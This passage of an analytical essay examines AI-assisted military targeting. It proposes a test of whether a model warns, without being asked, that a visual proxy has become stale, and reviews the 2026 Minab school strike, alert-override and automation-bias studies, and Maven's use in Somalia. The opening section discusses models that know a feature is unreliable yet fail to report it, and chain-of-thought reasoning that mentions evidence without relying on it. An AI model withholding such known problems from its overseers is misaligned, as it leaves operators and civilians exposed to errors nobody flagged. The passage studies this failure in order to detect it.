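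The researchers shouldn't ask the model for warnings at first, since an operator in a hurry might not ask for them. Afterward, the researchers would ask about each part of the task in a separate conversation, so that one question couldn't prompt the answer to another. If the model had given no warning, its answers would show where it went wrong.

| What the model gets wrong | What failed |
|---|---|
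| It can't say how the sector has changed | Noticing |
| It names a feature that the swaps show it doesn't use | Knowing |
| It answers both of those questions correctly but says the design still indicates the enemy | Connecting |
| It answers every question correctly but gave no warning unasked | Reporting |

Scoring the model's written reasoning would require finer distinctions. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) sorts reasoning by whether it never mentions a hint, mentions it without relying on it, or uses it as a reason. The same labels would work for the situation report. If a model repeated the news about the partner nation and then classified the vehicle by its design, its reasoning would be labeled as mentioning the report without relying on it.

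Researchers could then repeat the test with photographs of T-72s and no fine-tuning. If models flagged the invented design but not the T-72, it would probably be because associations from pretraining are harder for them to report, as the adapter results suggest.

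## Whether people act on a warning

A warning only helps if the people who receive it act on it. According to CNN's sources, senior US commanders received warnings that their information about targets in Iran was badly out of date and approved the strikes anyway, including one that hit a school.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US forces were attacking a neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard at the time, and the school's building had once belonged to that base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 that showed the school and the base in one compound, and images from 2016 that showed a fence between them and a separate entrance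 for the school.

The target database still listed the site as military. US Central Command used outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency to work out the strike's coordinates, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

In July, a group of senators wrote to the Pentagon about press reports on the investigation (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). According to those reports, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a tool that wasn't connected to the target database. Analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database.

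In CNN's account, reported in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed later warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. According to Common Dreams, the messages said the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". As reported, the commanders were warned only about the age of the information, and the warning that mentioned a school never reached the database.

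These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon hasn't published its own account. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon still hadn't released them by November 26. One US official told CNN that the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed further examination.

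A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The US government rejected the report. The finding about the point of impact is compatible with CNN's account, because a missile can land exactly where its operators aimed it even if the coordinates came from an incorrect record.

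The Minab error came from a stale record, and no public evidence shows that a trained model had learned to treat such buildings as military. The case is still relevant because the building's present use was inferred from its former place in a compound. That inference was sound until the building became a school, and a building that loses its military use can stop being a lawful target. Unlike the Czech T-72s at Hohenfels, which could look just like enemy tanks, the Minab site had changed visibly in satellite images.

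### Conflicting accounts of AI's role and the death toll

The military used AI to choose targets in this campaign. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). With Maven's help, the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

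Sources disagree on whether the software contributed to this strike. O'Connor cites media reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame human analysts and think AI would have been unlikely to make this error. The New York Times (2026) reports that officials also described the mistake as a common human error in wartime.

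These accounts are partly compatible, because software that draws on a database can speed up a strike on a wrongly listed building without having caused the error. None of them establishes whether Maven recommended the school.

The number of deaths is also uncertain. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* gives a lower total than the senators' letter. Shalev's newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives the UN mission's count.

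| Count | All deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, according to Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, according to AP | 168 | Most of them |
| Senators' letter | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | More than 120 |
| UN mission, according to Shalev | 157 | 123 |

The two versions of the state media figure suggest that some outlets may have reported a total of 168 as the number of children. AP's figures for the UN report are close to Shalev's. They give at least 178 deaths from two strikes, including 22 from the other strike.

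### How often doctors override alerts

Doctors, like commanders, often dismiss warnings. Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might be dangerous. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts.

Many alerts are unnecessary, so a high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. Doctors overrode 52.6% of the 157,483 alerts examined in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014). The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and considered 53% of them appropriate.

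| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |

Doctors dismissed the two types about equally often, although they were usually right to dismiss one and usually wrong to dismiss the other.

Alerts about old intelligence could encourage the same habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 targets carry such an alert and 20 of the sites have changed use. A commander who dismisses every alert is right about the site 98% of the time, but approves strikes on 20 places that may be schools, clinics or homes. The commander would also learn from experience that the alerts rarely matter, especially if nobody reports back on those 20 strikes.

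### Automation bias

Even without a warning, people could notice that a machine's recommendation is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a standard category of cancer risk. The researchers showed them suggested categories, some deliberately wrong, that the radiologists believed came from an AI system.

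| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got most of these cases wrong, even though the researchers hadn't made the images harder to read.

Training people about AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a language model's output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with a model's recommendations available. For half the doctors, the recommendations were wrong in three of the six cases. Those doctors averaged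 about 73%, and the others about 85%. The drop in the three affected cases was probably larger, because the average includes the three cases with correct advice.

In both experiments, the wrong advice came without a warning. A drone operator who read "hostile, but this design no longer shows a vehicle's side" would have more reason to doubt the advice than these doctors had. But the message would still give a definite answer, and the record on drug alerts suggests that many people would accept that answer despite the warning.

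### Checks that don't depend on noticing

Because people often dismiss warnings, one response is to require a check before anyone can act. US forces had already adopted several such checks. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) lists multiple intelligence sources, teams that advise on the civilian environment, and confirmation that a target is a lawful military objective before anyone approves a strike. ProPublica adds that the Defense Department had begun an ambitious program to reduce civilian harm.

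An expiry date for records would fit the Minab case well. If a target's record became unusable after, say, two years without a re-check, commanders could have rejected it for its age alone, without knowing about the school. Analysts had reviewed this site repeatedly without the entry changing, so the re-check would have to use new evidence, and someone would have to enter the result in the database that planners use.

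The alerts in the targeting system were a weaker form of this rule, because commanders could bypass them. How easily people can bypass an alert can make a large difference. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial in two hospitals that randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to standard practice or to an alert that was very hard to override. The alert warned against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Clinicians who received the strict alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% under standard practice. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

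A hard stop therefore needs an exception for urgent cases, and someone has to decide when to grant it. At Minab, the senior commanders who wanted the targets reportedly bypassed the warnings. That is a reason to give the power to halt a strike or refuse an exception to an officer who isn't responsible for producing targets. Such an officer would still face pressure from superiors, and refusing an exception in a real emergency could get people on the officer's own side killed.

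### When the checkers share the proxy

A second observer may not catch an error, because two people can make the same mistake for the same reason. At Hohenfels, many soldiers separately mistook Soviet-designed vehicles for the enemy's. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automated system hadn't flagged, and just as likely to follow its directions when other instruments contradicted them. Training about automation bias reduced the second kind of error but not the first.

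Some invented numbers show why a second reviewer may add so little. Suppose a reviewer misses 20 of every 100 outdated records. If a second reviewer's misses were independent, the two would both miss only 4. But suppose that for 15 of the 20, nothing in the file shows that the site has changed. Anyone who works from that file will miss all 15. The other 85 records contain some sign of the change, and each reviewer misses 5 of them at random, so the expected number that both miss is

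15 + 85 × (5/85)² ≈ 15.3.

A third or fourth reviewer would bring this only to 15. Even a less experienced reviewer could do much better with a recent satellite photograph, because it contains information that the file lacks. Similarly, Semafor wrote that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the Minab target unless they compared old images with current ones.

Software could make part of that comparison. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts propose automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any anomalies. These checks would add an independent source and produce a more specific warning than one about a record's age, but a commander could still ignore it. They also depend on the map being current, which is far from certain in a war zone.

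The objection is also about time pressure. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. The New Arab reports that analysts were also unable to update all the information before the strikes on Iran began.

Time pressure is a better excuse for skipping checks during a campaign than before one that the attacker has chosen to start. If re-checking a target took two hours (an invented figure), 50 analysts could re-check the first day's 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. The senators wrote in their letter that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The same analysts would need 13 weeks to re-check the 13,000 targets that the campaign had struck after a month.

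Checking after a strike avoids the time pressure, but it is too late to help the people in the building. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up this kind of error, and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results. After Minab, the military completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week. By early July, it had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence, according to Cohen. One official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. Central Command had also restricted access to interviews that could have helped other commanders avoid the same mistake.

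### Early AI targeting in Somalia

Airwars, which records civilian casualties, has tried to assess from outside how AI affected earlier US strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published with The Intercept on November 18, reports that civilian harm increased after the US introduced AI to its targeting in Somalia. It found no evidence that AI had reduced harm.

The software came from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that trained algorithms to recognize people and vehicles in drone footage and other images. The journalist Katrina Manson reports that it arrived at Baledogle Airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Its developers had already trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country.

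Shabibi also describes a 2019 case in Syria, where US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. Detecting a vehicle near a raid doesn't establish who is inside it, so better detection can produce more targets without improving the judgment about them.

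The Somalia analysis is evidence against assuming that AI makes strikes safer for civilians. It can't show that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes that used Maven is classified and outsiders can't compare strikes with and without it. Comparing the years before and after also captures the effects of other changes, such as President Trump's loosening of the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017.

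Total harm can rise even when the average strike harms fewer civilians. Suppose, hypothetically, that the number of strikes rose from 20 to 50 a year and the average number of civilians harmed per strike fell from 0.4 to 0.3. The yearly total would rise from 8 to 15. Faster targeting makes such a pattern plausible. To separate the software's effect on the number of strikes from its effect on harm per strike, researchers would need to know which strikes used it, how many there were and what commanders knew about each target. They would also need to account for the possibility that commanders used Maven on the harder cases.
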